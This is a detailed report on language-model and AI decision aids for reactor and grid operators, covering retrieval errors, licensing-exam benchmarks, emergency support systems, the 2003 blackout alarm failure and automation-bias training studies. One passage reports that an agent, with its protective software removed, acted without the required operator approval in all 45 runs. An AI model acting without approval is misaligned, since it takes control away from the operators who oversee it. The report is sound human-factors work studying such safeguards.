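NIVA relies on retrieval. Software cuts the documents into passages, finds those that best match a question, and gives them to the language model, which writes an answer from them. The model can therefore use records that were not in its training data.

Errors can enter at the search. Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, used a standard method that scores passages by the words they share with the question and counts rare words more heavily:

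weight of a word = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

N is the number of passages and n is the number that contain the word. If "pressure" appears in 500 of 1,000 passages, its weight is 0.69. If "pressuriser" appears in ten, its weight is 4.56, so a question about the pressuriser will usually bring up the right passages. But someone who uses another name for the same part may get nothing useful. NIVA searches by meaning, which should help, though a record can be close in meaning and still concern the wrong equipment.

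Retrieved text can also make answers worse. Hwang and colleagues gave an untrained model equal-length passages from engineering handbooks. Its accuracy rose by 15 points on text-only exam questions but fell by nearly nine points on questions with a diagram.

According to Nuclear Engineering International, every NIVA answer includes citations that staff can check. Staff who open a cited record can see whether it concerns the right component and supports the answer, but they can't tell from it whether the search missed a more relevant record. An operator with three minutes to act may notice the citation without checking it.

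### Putting a diagnosis into words

*Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, 2024), from Argonne National Laboratory, gives the language model a narrower job. A physics-based program called PRO-AID diagnoses the fault, and GPT-4 explains the diagnosis and answers the operator's questions about it. PRO-AID contains equations that the sensor readings must satisfy when everything is working. For the gas tank, one equation might be that the flow in minus the flow out equals the rate at which the amount of gas in the tank changes. The difference between the two sides is called the residual. If it is clearly not zero, at least one sensor or component in that equation has a fault. Different faults disturb different sets of equations, so the pattern of residuals can point to the cause.

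In the team's demonstration, staff at a liquid-sodium test facility added 10°C to the output of one temperature sensor. About a minute later, five residuals had moved away from zero. The pattern matched a fault in that sensor, and the language model correctly identified the fault.

The published answers also contain small problems, even though the diagnosis was correct. The explanation gives two of the five equations the same name although they use different sensors, which looks like a copying slip. When the team asked about a healthy sensor, the answer described its readings as "becoming less consistent over time" and then concluded that it was working normally. In the answer about the faulty sensor, a sudden rise in the same measure of variability had counted as a sign of trouble. Here the language model was interpreting statistics itself instead of restating PRO-AID's result, so the operator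 could no longer rely on the physics-based diagnosis to prevent a mistake.

An operator can check this kind of tool's diagnosis by working out what else should be true if it is correct. For example, if the tank's valve is stuck open, gas should be flowing through the line behind it. Dave and colleagues note that operators tend to test a diagnosis this way, and the tool helps by listing the sensors involved. But the demonstration covered only one fault and did not measure whether operators understood more or acted better. Newer models would probably make fewer copying errors than GPT-4, but that would not show whether operators catch the errors that remain.

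*Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework* (2025) describes a related design that uses a stored map of how the parts of a nuclear system depend on one another. The language model did well on 60 test questions, but these again tested the software, not operators.

### Asking a simulation

A language model can also draw its answers from a simulation. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) links GPT-4o to a laboratory rig and its digital twin. The operator types a question, the software adds context, and GPT-4o writes the reply. In a design like this, the model can misread or miscopy a number even when the simulation is right.

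Mylonas and colleagues prevent that by not letting the model write the numerical results. Suppose an operator asks whether the grid could withstand the loss of a certain line at 6 pm. The model selects one of the permitted analysis programs and fills in the line and the time. Separate software checks the request, runs the program on a digital twin of the Greek transmission grid, and inserts the results into the answer, each with its unit, variable and time.

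The number can still be the answer to the wrong question. If the operator means this evening but the model enters tomorrow's date, a predicted loading of 96% may be accurate for tomorrow but useless to the operator. A careful reader can catch this error because the date appears beside the number, but a mismatch between the digital twin and the real grid is much harder to notice. An assistant using the declared output of the Dutch facility that reported 0 MW while producing 70 MW would have given a precise answer based on a grid state that was wrong by 70 MW.

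The team tested the system on 118 tasks. The main model selected the right program in 96.5% of 590 runs and completed the task in 93.7%, so about 37 runs failed. The separate software enforced its rules in every run. Mylonas and colleagues repeated the test with four language models, and the software again enforced its rules in all 1,416 runs.

They estimate from this, with 95% confidence, that the rules hold at least 99.8% of the time, because if nothing goes wrong in n independent runs, the true failure rate is probably below about 3/n, or 0.2% here. But the 1,416 runs repeat the same 118 tasks three times on each of four models. They are much less varied than 1,416 separate requests from operators, so the real uncertainty is larger.

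### Letting the model take the steps

An agent is a language model that carries out a series of steps instead of only answering. In the Greek system, the agent can propose actions with outside effects, such as sending a notification, but the operator has to approve each one. Each approval works once, for one user and one exact action, so the agent cannot reuse permission for one switch to operate another. When Mylonas and colleagues removed the protective software, the same model acted without approval in all 45 runs that required approval. Only 39.2% of its answers then contained numbers that the simulation supported. Instructions to the model would have been a poor substitute for the protective software.

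Requiring the operator's approval stops the agent from acting alone, but it does not improve the operator's judgement. An operator who has approved 50 sensible requests during a shift may not read the next one closely. The approval screen needs to show at least what will change and which instrument reading would contradict the agent's reason for changing it.

Other software can check some of a language model's plans before the operator sees them. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) describes a model that proposes which lines to open when a utility cuts power to reduce the risk of wildfires. The model learned by imitating an optimisation program's solutions, and existing grid software can test its plans. This can show that a plan would overload a line, but not that a crew is working on one of the lines, unless someone has entered that information.

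For longer studies, the operator or engineer needs to check the work along the way. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) describes agents that run studies for grid operators, such as comparing ways to relieve a problem, and includes points where a person reviews the work. If an agent loads the wrong version of the grid at the start, the conclusion can be wrong even if every later calculation is correct. A reviewer could easily spot the wrong version at the first step but might never see it in the final report.

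### Passing the operators' exam

Hwang and colleagues tested a language model on questions from the NRC's licensing exams for reactor operators. They used 697 multiple-choice questions from 14 exams set between 2015 and 2021, seven for each of the two main American reactor types. The pass mark was 80%. They chose Gemma 4 31B, which can run on one workstation without a network connection, because many utilities cannot send plant data to an outside service. Larger commercial models would probably score higher.

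The team tried the original model and two versions fine-tuned on 3,577 questions with worked answers from a stronger model. They trained one version on the questions and answers alone and added handbook passages to the training data for the other. They split the handbooks either into fixed-length pieces or at section headings.

| Version of the model | Handbook passages during the exam | Papers passed (of 14) | Correct answers |
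|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0 | 51.9% |
| Original | Fixed length | 0 | 62.3% |
| Original | By section | 0 | 64.6% |
| Fine-tuned | None | 4 | 75.6% |
| Fine-tuned | Fixed length | 8 | 79.8% |
| Fine-tuned | By section | 5 | 77.6% |
| Fine-tuned with passages | Fixed length | 5 | 77.5% |
| Fine-tuned with passages | By section | 4 | 75.5% |

Fine-tuning made a large difference, but the differences among the fine-tuned versions are small. The team trained each version only once, so chance could explain some of them. The best way to split the handbooks for search also changed after fine-tuning, so a plant that replaces its model should test its document search again.

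Eight passes is less impressive than it sounds. A model with a 79.8% chance of answering each question correctly would pass between seven and eight of these papers on average, scoring just above the pass mark on some and just below it on others. Hwang and colleagues rightly do not claim that their model passes the exam. They also looked for evaluation questions that closely resembled the training material. With those removed, the best version scored almost exactly the same and passed nine papers, so near-copies do not seem to explain the result.

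The exam, which the NRC discontinued in 2022, covered only general engineering knowledge. It had no questions about emergency procedures or a particular plant's systems, and licence applicants also had to pass a plant-specific written exam and an operating test. The best version of the model also did worse on questions with diagrams (68.4%) than on text-only questions (82.5%), which is a concern for work that depends heavily on displays.

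Even a perfect exam score would not show that a crew performs better with the model. An exam question supplies the relevant facts and four possible answers, whereas in a control room someone has to realise there is a question to ask, choose the readings that matter, and decide what to do before conditions change. The model's answers may also add nothing to what the crew already knows. In Copenhagen, software detected more cardiac arrests than dispatchers did, but showing them its alerts did not measurably improve their performance.

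Suppose an operator would answer 90 of 100 exam questions correctly and the model 80, and their mistakes are unrelated. The model would be right on eight of the ten questions the operator got wrong, but wrong on 18 that the operator got right. An operator who always deferred to the model would get 80 right instead of 90. To benefit from the model, the operator has to recognise the eight cases in which it is right and they are wrong, and the exam does not measure that skill.

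### An agent that estimates the operator's state

*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong et al., 2026) proposes restricting an agent according to how well the operator is probably coping. The system, designed for nuclear control rooms, first identifies the event from plant data. It then turns the written procedure into a path through the screens, including which menus to open and which controls to press. A computer model of human perception, memory and movement simulates a person following that path and estimates how long it will take.

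The time estimate gives a probability that the operator will not finish soon enough. Times vary around the estimate m, and Xiao and colleagues use a standard distribution in which the logarithm of the time has a standard deviation of 0.28. With a available minutes, the probability of running out of time is

P = 1 − Φ(ln(a/m) / 0.28)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a task typically takes eight minutes and 11 are available, P is about 13%. With 16 minutes available, it falls below 1%.

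A language model separately estimates the chance of a mistake in understanding or deciding, using factors such as task complexity. A "safety gate" combines the two risks. When the combined risk is low, the agent may give minor help finding the right screen. When it is high, the agent can only suggest actions and explain the risk, and the operator has to approve the actions.

The gate makes sense as a way to stop an agent from taking over while the operator is confused. But it also gives the operator more to read and decide when the system estimates that they are overloaded. The language model's risk assessment is also slow. It takes up to 150 seconds, which would use most of the three minutes the crew in the gas tank example has to decide.

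The validation provides little evidence on whether NuHF-Claw would help a crew. Xiao and colleagues report recruiting three graduate students, training them on a reactor simulator, and offering a reward for speed while they worked through shutdown procedures. The paper later refers to six participants, which better fits the roughly three hours of data it reports from sessions of 20 to 40 minutes. *InSight-R* (2025) describes an almost identical experiment with six graduate students, so the two papers may share data.

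Xiao and colleagues report that the simulated person's timing closely matched the students' cursor movements, and that its estimated workload agreed with questionnaires. These results help predict how long a trained student takes to follow a path through the screens. The study included no licensed operators, and the team did not test awareness against answers to questions about the plant or compare students working with and without the agent.

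The students also used a paper card, circling each action before taking it and crossing it off afterwards. They skipped no steps. Xiao and colleagues credit the card, but every student used one, so the experiment cannot show whether it was responsible.

### What operators might miss

Yamani and colleagues describe how operators could ask a chat tool for the plant's status instead of gathering readings by hand, and call this a fundamental shift in how operators work. Gathering readings is slow, but an operator who looks up the tank pressure may also notice an unusual flow reading on the same display. An operator who asks the chat tool for the pressure gets only that reading. People also tend to ask about what they already suspect, so an operator who thinks a sensor is drifting may ask only about the sensor and miss a problem with the valve.

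This loss of awareness is inferred rather than observed in trials with operators. The nearest evidence comes from the formaldehyde experiment, in which people with AI advice were worse at explaining what their actions would change. The participants were mostly students, and their tool was not a language model. A language model could instead improve awareness if operators used the time it saved to check more of the plant, or if putting a question into words made them think harder about the problem.

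Summaries carry a different risk, because they can omit the most important fact even when every statement in them is true. A summary of the gas tank might report that the pressure is 7.2 bar, the limit is 5 bar, and the supply is normal. If it leaves out the flow through a line that should be shut, the operator has no reason to suspect the valve. Inserting numbers directly from the simulation would not help, because the numbers in the summary are already correct.

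In the PRO-AID demonstration, the language model's answer ends with a list of the sensors behind the diagnosis, but leaves out four readings that PRO-AID had calculated to stand in for missing sensors. The omission may be deliberate, and the shorter list is convenient because operators can inspect only the physical sensors. But a calculated reading can also be wrong if the equipment or measurements behind it are faulty. The demonstration shows that a language model's summary can leave out part of the evidence for a diagnosis, but not how this affects an operator.

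Fluent wording can also hide how unreliable an answer is. On one of the 14 exam papers, Hwang and colleagues' best model scored 68%, about 11 points below its average for that reactor type. The original model scored only slightly below its own average on the same paper, so they think the training questions left a gap. They warn that an assistant would sound just as confident when its training had such a gap. That is plausible, but they measured only whether the answers were correct, not how confident the answers sounded or whether readers could tell correct answers from wrong ones.

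Even with an accurate confidence level for each answer as a whole, the operator would not know which part to check. An answer rated 85% might identify the right valve but give the wrong reason for the fault.

The wording of a language model's answers may affect how much operators trust it. Yamani and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people trusted AI more when it performed well and was reliable, but also when it seemed more humanlike or had a better reputation. A tool that converses pleasantly could therefore gain trust without becoming more accurate. People who understood AI better or had more expertise in their task also tended to trust it more, which is reassuring only if their understanding helps them recognise when it is wrong.

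Perceived danger has no consistent effect on trust. In some of the studies that Yamani and colleagues reviewed, people facing a higher risk relied more on automation, sometimes more than on human teammates. In others, they trusted and used it less. In one study, people became more accurate but spent longer checking the automation's responses. Most of these findings come from general research on automation, so they can suggest hypotheses about control rooms but don't show how a reactor crew would treat a chat tool.

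Yamani and colleagues also discuss a formula in which trust depends on a person's general readiness to trust and on how trustworthy the system seems to that person in a given situation. Nobody has worked out how to combine the two. For the system's own characteristics, they suggest adding up scores for six attributes from a benchmark of language models, including truthfulness, safety, fairness and privacy. The total would be a poor guide for a control room, because a high score for privacy could make up for a low one for truthfulness.

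In 2025, the same team was running experiments on whether colour-coding a language model's confidence changes how people behave, what they look at and how much they trust it. The team was also comparing university students with employees of Idaho National Laboratory. This comparison could show whether knowledge of nuclear technology helps people judge the answers, but laboratory employees are not necessarily licensed operators and do not work under the pressures of a shift.

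## What happens in an emergency?

In routine work, an operator who doubts a tool's advice can usually take a few minutes to check it. In an emergency, operators have less time and face more alarms, often with several faults at once and instruments that may be wrong. A tool that sorts information quickly is most useful then, but a predictive tool's training data is least likely to cover these conditions.

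### Too many alarms to read

The Institution of Chemical Engineers defines an alarm flood as alarms arriving faster than the operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. The Energy Institute (2011) gives actual peaks of 180 alarms in ten minutes in petrochemicals, 220 in oil and gas and 350 in power, compared with a recommended peak of ten.

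An explosion injured 26 people at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in July 1994, after lightning disrupted the process. Alarms poured in for the five hours before the explosion, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a guidance page from HSE, Britain's safety regulator. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* reports that several operators missed liquid building up in a vessel, which overfilled and caused the explosion. In the last 11 minutes, two operators faced 275 alarms, one every 2.4 seconds. According to IChemE, operators facing alarms at such a rate cancelled them as a nuisance, without necessarily taking in what they meant.

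Grouping the alarms by cause would help with a flood like this, but an emergency may have more than one cause. Software that attributes 200 alarms to a lightning strike could hide the few caused by a separate blockage. The instruments may also be unreliable. The NRC's 2022 guidance on estimating human error warns that control-room interfaces can become unavailable or unreliable in hazardous events, and that even a well-designed one may not suit a situation its designers did not foresee.

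### Why the training data run out

A plant produces years of data on normal operation but almost none on severe accidents, so developers have to train diagnostic software largely on simulated accidents. They can simulate only a small share of what could happen. A plant with 50 possible faults has 1,225 possible pairs of faults and 19,600 possible groups of three. Each combination can start at different power levels and with different equipment out for maintenance. The crew's actions then change the readings, so two crews facing the same fault can soon see different data.

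Until the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, emergency procedures at nuclear plants covered only specific events, such as a broken steam pipe. They worked well for accidents that their writers had predicted but badly for others. Plants now combine them with procedures based on symptoms, which the crew can follow to keep the core cooled even if nobody knows what has broken. An AI tool that starts by diagnosing the accident can save time, but it also makes the response depend more on a correct diagnosis.

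### From the first alarm to a stable reactor

*Concept of an intelligent operator support system for initial emergency responses* (Kang and Lee, 2022) describes a tool for the first minutes of a nuclear emergency. The Emergency Guidance Intelligent System (EGIS) combines fixed rules, a map of how plant systems depend on one another, and a neural network that diagnoses the accident. Kang and Lee tried it on a simulated reactor with a 30 cm² break that let coolant escape.

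The reactor shuts down, and pumps should start automatically to replace the lost water. At least two have to run, but one fails. Under the existing procedure, the crew checks 71 devices and instruments, one after another. EGIS makes all these checks at once and prompts the operator to take a single action. It turns the injection system yellow on a diagram, along with the functions that depend on it, such as core cooling. The operator opens the injection display, sees that pump 1 has failed, and starts pump 3 by hand.

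This gives the operator one problem to solve instead of many separate symptoms, which is valuable in an alarm flood. However, if a faulty signal showed pump 1 as running, EGIS would not turn anything yellow. The operator would also have skipped most of the 71 checks, which Kang and Lee acknowledge help operators understand the state of the whole plant.

Once enough water is flowing, the neural network diagnoses the accident and the operator clicks a button to open the matching procedure. This could save several minutes of searching. But if the diagnosis is wrong, the crew may correctly follow the procedure for an accident that isn't happening. Checking the procedure's entry conditions, as in Cho and Lee's display, gives the crew a chance to notice the error before starting the procedure.

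Next, the crew needs to know which limit the plant is approaching. The replacement water comes from a storage tank, and in this simulator the tank's valves close when its level drops below 37.5%, which stops the injection. In another scenario, Kang and Lee set the level to 38%. EGIS warned that core cooling would fail, a danger that the existing procedure does not check for. But its map of the plant contains no information about time, so it could not show when. It classed the low level as a problem for later that the operator could dismiss by ticking a box, although the level was only half a percentage point above the limit.

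A forecast in minutes would be more useful, but it can also mislead if it assumes the flow won't change. A tank that will last 30 minutes with one pump running will last only 15 once the operator follows the advice to start a second pump of the same size.

The crew then follows the recovery procedure until the reactor is stable. In the Korean APR1400 reactor, a technical advisor checks the main safety functions every 15 minutes during this stage, and the crew returns to the diagnosis if one of them fails. These checks can expose a wrong diagnosis because they test whether the core is being cooled, whatever the cause of the accident. They offer less protection if the advisor reads the results from the same software that made the diagnosis.

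### Faster students, uncertain awareness

Kang and Lee did not test EGIS on people in 2022, but they did in a later experiment. *Insights from Human Performance Experiments Integrating Operator Support Systems in Emergency Situations* (Kang and Lee, 2024) describes that experiment, in which eight nuclear engineering students used EGIS and nine used paper procedures.

| Result | EGIS | Paper |
|---|---|---|
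| Mean time for the initial response | 2 min 47 s | 15 min 21 s |
| Tasks omitted | 1 | 5 |
| Wrong diagnoses | 0 of 8 | 2 of 9 |
| Workload on the Modified Cooper-Harper scale (lower means less) | 1.9 | 5.8 |

The gain in speed is too large to dismiss, but it may be smaller in a modern plant. The APR1400 already has computerised procedures, and in 2022 Kang and Lee had planned to compare EGIS with those, but they compared it with paper procedures instead. The difference in wrong diagnoses could easily be due to chance (p = 0.47 on Fisher's exact test), and Kang and Lee mention no scenario in which EGIS itself was wrong.

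Kang and Lee concluded that EGIS improved situational awareness. They measured it only with SART, and just two of its self-ratings differed significantly. Those two covered how variable the situation was and how people divided their attention, not how well they understood the situation. The students also worried that the system could reduce their overall awareness, and their eye movements did not differ significantly between the groups. The experiment therefore shows that EGIS made the initial response much faster, but not that the students who used it knew more about the plant.

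The students' worry influenced the next version of the system. In *Conceptual design of dynamic emergency operating procedural system for NPPs*, Kang and Lee extend this version to the later stages of an accident. It shows only the tasks that current conditions require, scores each safety function from 0 to 100 so that operators can see a gradual decline, and displays the likely consequences of a fault. These features might well support comprehension and projection. But when Kang and Lee verified the design on a simulated loss of coolant, the gain they reported was in time, and their graphs of how awareness changes with automation are hypotheses.

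The new version also weakens a safeguard that the first one relied on. In 2022, Kang and Lee argued that little harm would result if EGIS missed a task, because later procedures repeat the important ones. They now treat that repetition as a burden on the crew and design the system to remove it. They also assume that a separate AI supplies a reliable diagnosis. Repeated checks waste time when everything works, but they would also help a crew catch something the software had left out.

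*AutoGraph* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2025) has the same gap. It describes software that finds the right controls on a reactor's screens and clicks through a procedure automatically, and it reports large time savings. As in the NuHF-Claw study, the participants were graduate students rewarded for speed. The team recorded screens, cursor movements and video, but did not measure what the students understood.

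### Ten minutes and a wrong diagnosis

Suppose a crew has ten minutes before the pressure in a system reaches its limit. An AI tool gives the wrong diagnosis, and the crew follows its advice for six minutes before realising that the pressure is not responding. Diagnosing the fault by hand then takes five minutes, so the crew finds it one minute after the pressure reaches the limit. Without the tool, the crew would have had five minutes left for the repair.

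The NRC's method calls the chance of running out of time Pt:

Pt = P(time required > time available)

Both times are uncertain. The conference paper *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024) warns that using a single figure for the time required can hide the risk that comes from differences between crews and plant conditions. For example, suppose a typical crew takes five minutes to diagnose the fault by hand, crews vary as much as in the NuHF-Claw formula, and the time limit is exactly ten minutes.

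| Situation | Time left to diagnose by hand | Chance of running out |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 10 min | 0.7% |
| Crew drops the wrong advice after 3 minutes | 7 min | 11% |
| Crew drops the wrong advice after 6 minutes | 4 min | 79% |

Suppose the tool is right 95% of the time, and the crew finishes in one minute when it is. If crews follow wrong advice for six minutes, the average time falls from about five minutes to one and a half, but the overall chance of running out of time rises from 0.7% to 3.9% (5% of 79%). If they drop wrong advice after three minutes, the chance is 0.6%, slightly lower than without the tool. A study that reports only average response times would not show this difference in risk.

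The tool looks much better when diagnosis by hand is slow. If a typical crew needed 12 minutes, it would miss the ten-minute limit 74% of the time on its own, but only about 5% of the time with the tool. Following the tool is then the better choice, because the crew is unlikely to diagnose the problem in time without it.

A crew could therefore decide in advance how long to give the tool's diagnosis before switching to working by hand. If ten minutes are available and working by hand typically takes five, the crew would have to switch after about two minutes to keep the chance of running out of time after wrong advice at 5%. Switching after five minutes would leave half of all crews too little time. The crew also needs to know what should have changed by the two-minute mark, such as a flow that should have stopped.

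The NRC's calculation would not include the six lost minutes automatically. Pt assumes that the crew works at a normal pace without complications. Mistakes, including those due to time pressure, go into a second probability, Pc, and the total is

P = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

An analyst who entered only the ten minutes available and the five needed to do the work by hand would get a Pt of 0.7%. The total would include the danger of following the tool only if the analyst also counted a wrong diagnosis as a possible failure of understanding.

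### The alarms that stopped in Ohio

Operators can check wrong advice against the state of the plant, but when a tool stops without anyone noticing, they have no such clue that something is wrong. A conventional alarm program failed this way during the North American blackout of 14 August 2003, which affected about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand, according to the official *Interim Report* (2003). Because the program was not AI, the case is evidence about silent failure, not about how operators use predictions.

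The investigators traced the failure to the control room of FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio. Its alarm program stalled shortly after 14:14, while handling an alarm. The operators received no more alarms and no warning that the program had stopped. The rest of the system went on collecting mostly valid data. If the operators had known about the fault, they could have slowly searched the displays by hand for lines that had switched off. Instead, they took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was fine.

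At 14:32 a neighbouring utility, AEP, called about a FirstEnergy line that had briefly switched off. The operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major lines failed after touching overgrown trees. None was carrying more than its rated load, but each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines. Other callers, including a nuclear plant and the regional grid coordinators, also reported signs of trouble, but the operators kept judging these reports against a system that had stopped giving alarms.

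When the main server failed at 14:41, the alarm program, still stalled, moved to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Some paper charts kept scrolling while their pens repeated the last valid reading, drawing a flat line that made the grid look steady. IT staff restarted the main server at 15:08, and its checks showed every program running, but the alarms were still frozen. The staff did not ask the operators whether alarms were coming through, and first heard of the problem from the control room at 15:42.

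Untrimmed trees and other failures also contributed to the blackout, so a working alarm program might not have prevented it. But the case shows why a light that only indicates that the program is running is not enough. A better check would send a harmless test fault through the whole chain every minute and sound a separate alarm if the expected warning did not appear on the operator's screen. The same check would suit a predictive tool, because operators can just as easily assume that no warning means no problem. It would detect a tool that had frozen, but not one that was working normally and failed to recognise an unfamiliar fault.

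### Support that responds to workload

A busy operator can overlook even a clear warning, so some researchers have tried simplifying the display when workload rises. In *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* (2016), Aricò, Borghini and colleagues tested this on 12 air traffic control students near the end of their three-year training. Software estimated each student's workload from EEG, averaged over 30 seconds. When the estimate passed the student's personal threshold, the radar display hid non-critical alerts and aircraft that would not enter the sector. It also highlighted whichever aircraft was calling on the radio and made collision warnings more noticeable.

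Each student worked through two 15-minute scenarios that went from easy to hard, one with this support available and one without. The support came on more often in the hard part (p = 0.04), as intended. When the support was available, students completed actions on the interface faster (p = 0.045), and their workload in the hard part, measured from brain activity, was lower (p = 0.04). Students' own ratings of their workload were not significantly different (p = 0.068).

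Highlighting the calling aircraft might speed up a controller at any time, so the benefit may not have come from the timing of the support. The experiment had no condition in which the support stayed on throughout. In the calibration data, the software was only 75% accurate, on average, at telling easy traffic from hard. In an emergency, such errors could delay help or change the display while the operator is searching it.

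Aricò and colleagues did not measure situational awareness, although the support changed what the students could see. Hiding an irrelevant aircraft reduces clutter, but only if the software is right about its route. Using workload as the trigger is also a problem, because an operator who has not noticed the emergency may be relaxed, as FirstEnergy's operators could have been early that afternoon, and would get no extra help. A plant could avoid this by also using plant conditions, such as the start of an alarm flood, to trigger the support.

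### When the tool drops out

Support that switches on and off makes it harder for a crew to know what the software is doing, and a breakdown during an event is worse. One operator may still be acting on the tool's last diagnosis while another assumes the tool is still monitoring the tank level. Even a skilled crew has to agree that the tool has stopped working before it can take over. The lumberjack hypothesis predicts that crews used to more help will find it harder to take over.

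At FirstEnergy, the IT staff knew that the servers had failed and the operators knew that callers were reporting lines out of service, but nobody connected the two. The NRC's method lists shared situational awareness as part of coordination between teams, which it analyses separately from communication within a crew. That distinction applies well to an AI tool, because the people who maintain it will often work outside the control room and may learn of a fault first. They need to call the operators at once, before they start fixing the fault.

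Whoever notices that the tool has failed should say so aloud and name the jobs it was doing, so that someone can take over each one. For the leaking reactor, one operator might watch the storage tank while another confirms the number of pumps running. The crew then has to compare current readings, agree on the likely cause, and work out which limit the plant will reach next and when. It should treat the tool's last diagnosis as a suggestion to check. The display can help by removing old advice or clearly marking when it was given, since a frozen forecast of "11 minutes to limit" becomes more wrong with every minute.

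Restarting the AI tool is a decision for the crew as well as the IT staff. After 15:42, FirstEnergy's operators and IT staff discussed a full restart of the control system, which later proved to be the only cure for the alarm fault. They decided against it because the grid was already precarious and the operators would have had even less to work with during the restart. If a plant runs its AI tool separately from the basic displays and alarms, the crew can keep using those while staff restart the tool.

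## What training keeps operators able to oversee the tool?

Crews need practice running the process manually so that they can take over when an AI tool stops. To handle a tool that keeps running but gives wrong advice, they must also know what kinds of mistakes it makes and be able to check its advice in the few minutes an emergency allows. Researchers have mostly studied these abilities one at a time, and mostly in students.

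### Meeting a failure or hearing about one

In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested whether a warning is enough to make people check a tool. Their 24 participants supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. A tool diagnosed each fault, such as a leaking valve or a failed sensor, and recommended what to do. During training, some participants saw the tool fail, while the others were only told that it could. Readings stayed hidden until a participant clicked on them, so the researchers could measure checking by how much of the relevant information each person opened before accepting a diagnosis.

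In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), participants who had experienced failures of the tool checked its diagnoses significantly more than those who had not. When the tool later gave all 24 participants a wrong diagnosis, five of them (21%) followed it, and those five had generally checked less. If the two groups were equal in size, even a four-to-one split of those five between them could easily be due to chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that experiencing failures makes people check more than that it stops them from following wrong advice.

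### A lesson that does not spread

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey used the same simulator to test a different failure, in which the tool misses a fault and gives no alert. They analysed data from 23 engineering students, who first spent a four-hour session learning to find and fix faults by hand. The researchers then warned all the students that the tool could fail. For about half of them, the tool also missed two of the ten faults in training.

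In the 100-minute test that followed, the tool handled the first nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. It later missed another fault and misdiagnosed the last one.

| Result | Warned only | Also met missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Relevant readings checked before accepting a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |

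The students who had only received a warning caught up with the trained students as soon as they experienced one tool failure. Training taught only what a real failure would have taught, but it let students learn it where a mistake does no damage.

The lesson did not help students catch wrong diagnoses. Both groups checked diagnoses equally little, and 74% of the students followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, with almost no difference between the groups. By then every student had seen the tool miss at least two faults. An earlier experiment by the same team found the reverse pattern. People who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more carefully, but did not check the system more often while the tool reported nothing wrong.

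Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function the tool performs. That is manageable for a tool that only detects and diagnoses faults, but a language-model tool may search records, summarise alarms and suggest actions. An operator who has seen it cite the wrong record might still trust its summaries.

### A larger replication

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested 88 engineering students who had all passed a test of manual fault-finding. The tool gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the working session. Later, after either five or 20 correct diagnoses, it gave every student a wrong one. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the tool fail before followed this wrong advice (20%), compared with two of the 44 who had (5%). The researchers report p < 0.03 for this difference. Fisher's exact test, which suits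 such small counts better, gives p = 0.049.

After an early failure, the students' trust fell sharply and recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but they went on opening 97% of the relevant readings, compared with 92% among the others. Plant managers who ask operators how much they trust the tool could therefore wrongly conclude that the training has worn off.

Checking the readings did not always help. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed to reject it, but four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. An instructor who only watched which displays the students opened would not have noticed these four students' mistakes.

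These experiments have limits that matter for control rooms. The longest gap between the early failure and the final one was about two hours, whereas an operator may have to remember a training session for months. The participants were students using an unfamiliar system. Neither paper reports how often participants rejected correct diagnoses, although calibrated reliance also requires accepting the tool's diagnosis when it is right.

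Professional experience does not remove the problem. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots followed a tool's wrong advice about ice on the aircraft, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The abstract of a review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that automation bias affects experts too and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Training did not eliminate errors in either of the later experiments, but it is still useful, since experiencing a failure reduced them in both.

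### Too much suspicion

Training can also make operators too distrustful. If a third of the advice in the simulator is wrong, operators may learn to doubt a tool that is right 95% of the time on shift. The earlier calculation showed that operators who catch 90% of such a tool's errors can still be right less often than the tool if they reject 7% of its correct advice. A plant may accept lower overall accuracy to catch more errors where wrong advice is especially dangerous, but it should make that choice deliberately.

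The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists helping users form accurate expectations of a system as one possible remedy for automation bias. In a control room, operators need examples of the tool's real errors as well as an overall accuracy figure. Training should group these errors by what they have in common, such as a missing measurement or maintenance work missing from the tool's input data. It also has to show operators cases where the tool is reliable, or they will spend time checking the wrong things. Some of this knowledge goes out of date when the developer updates the tool, so a major update should trigger new training.

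### How quickly skills fade

Operators who are out of practice may know what to do but be unable to do it in time. Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, measured this in three experiments, each with 80 engineering students. In two hours, the students learned to start up a simulated waste-water plant, a 13-step task with a time limit of three or four minutes. One experiment used a fixed sequence, another added steps that depended on a temperature, and the last added a second sequence to run at the same time.

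A week later, three-quarters of the students had a refresher of about 30 minutes. All the students tried the start-up again two weeks after the original training. The table shows the average share of possible mistakes they made.

| Refresher | Fixed sequence | Steps depend on temperature | Two sequences at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 67% | 64% |
| Questions on a computer | 42% | 60% | 43% |
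| One start-up, as a test | 39% | 60% | 48% |
| Four start-ups, with the manual | 26% | 35% | 35% |

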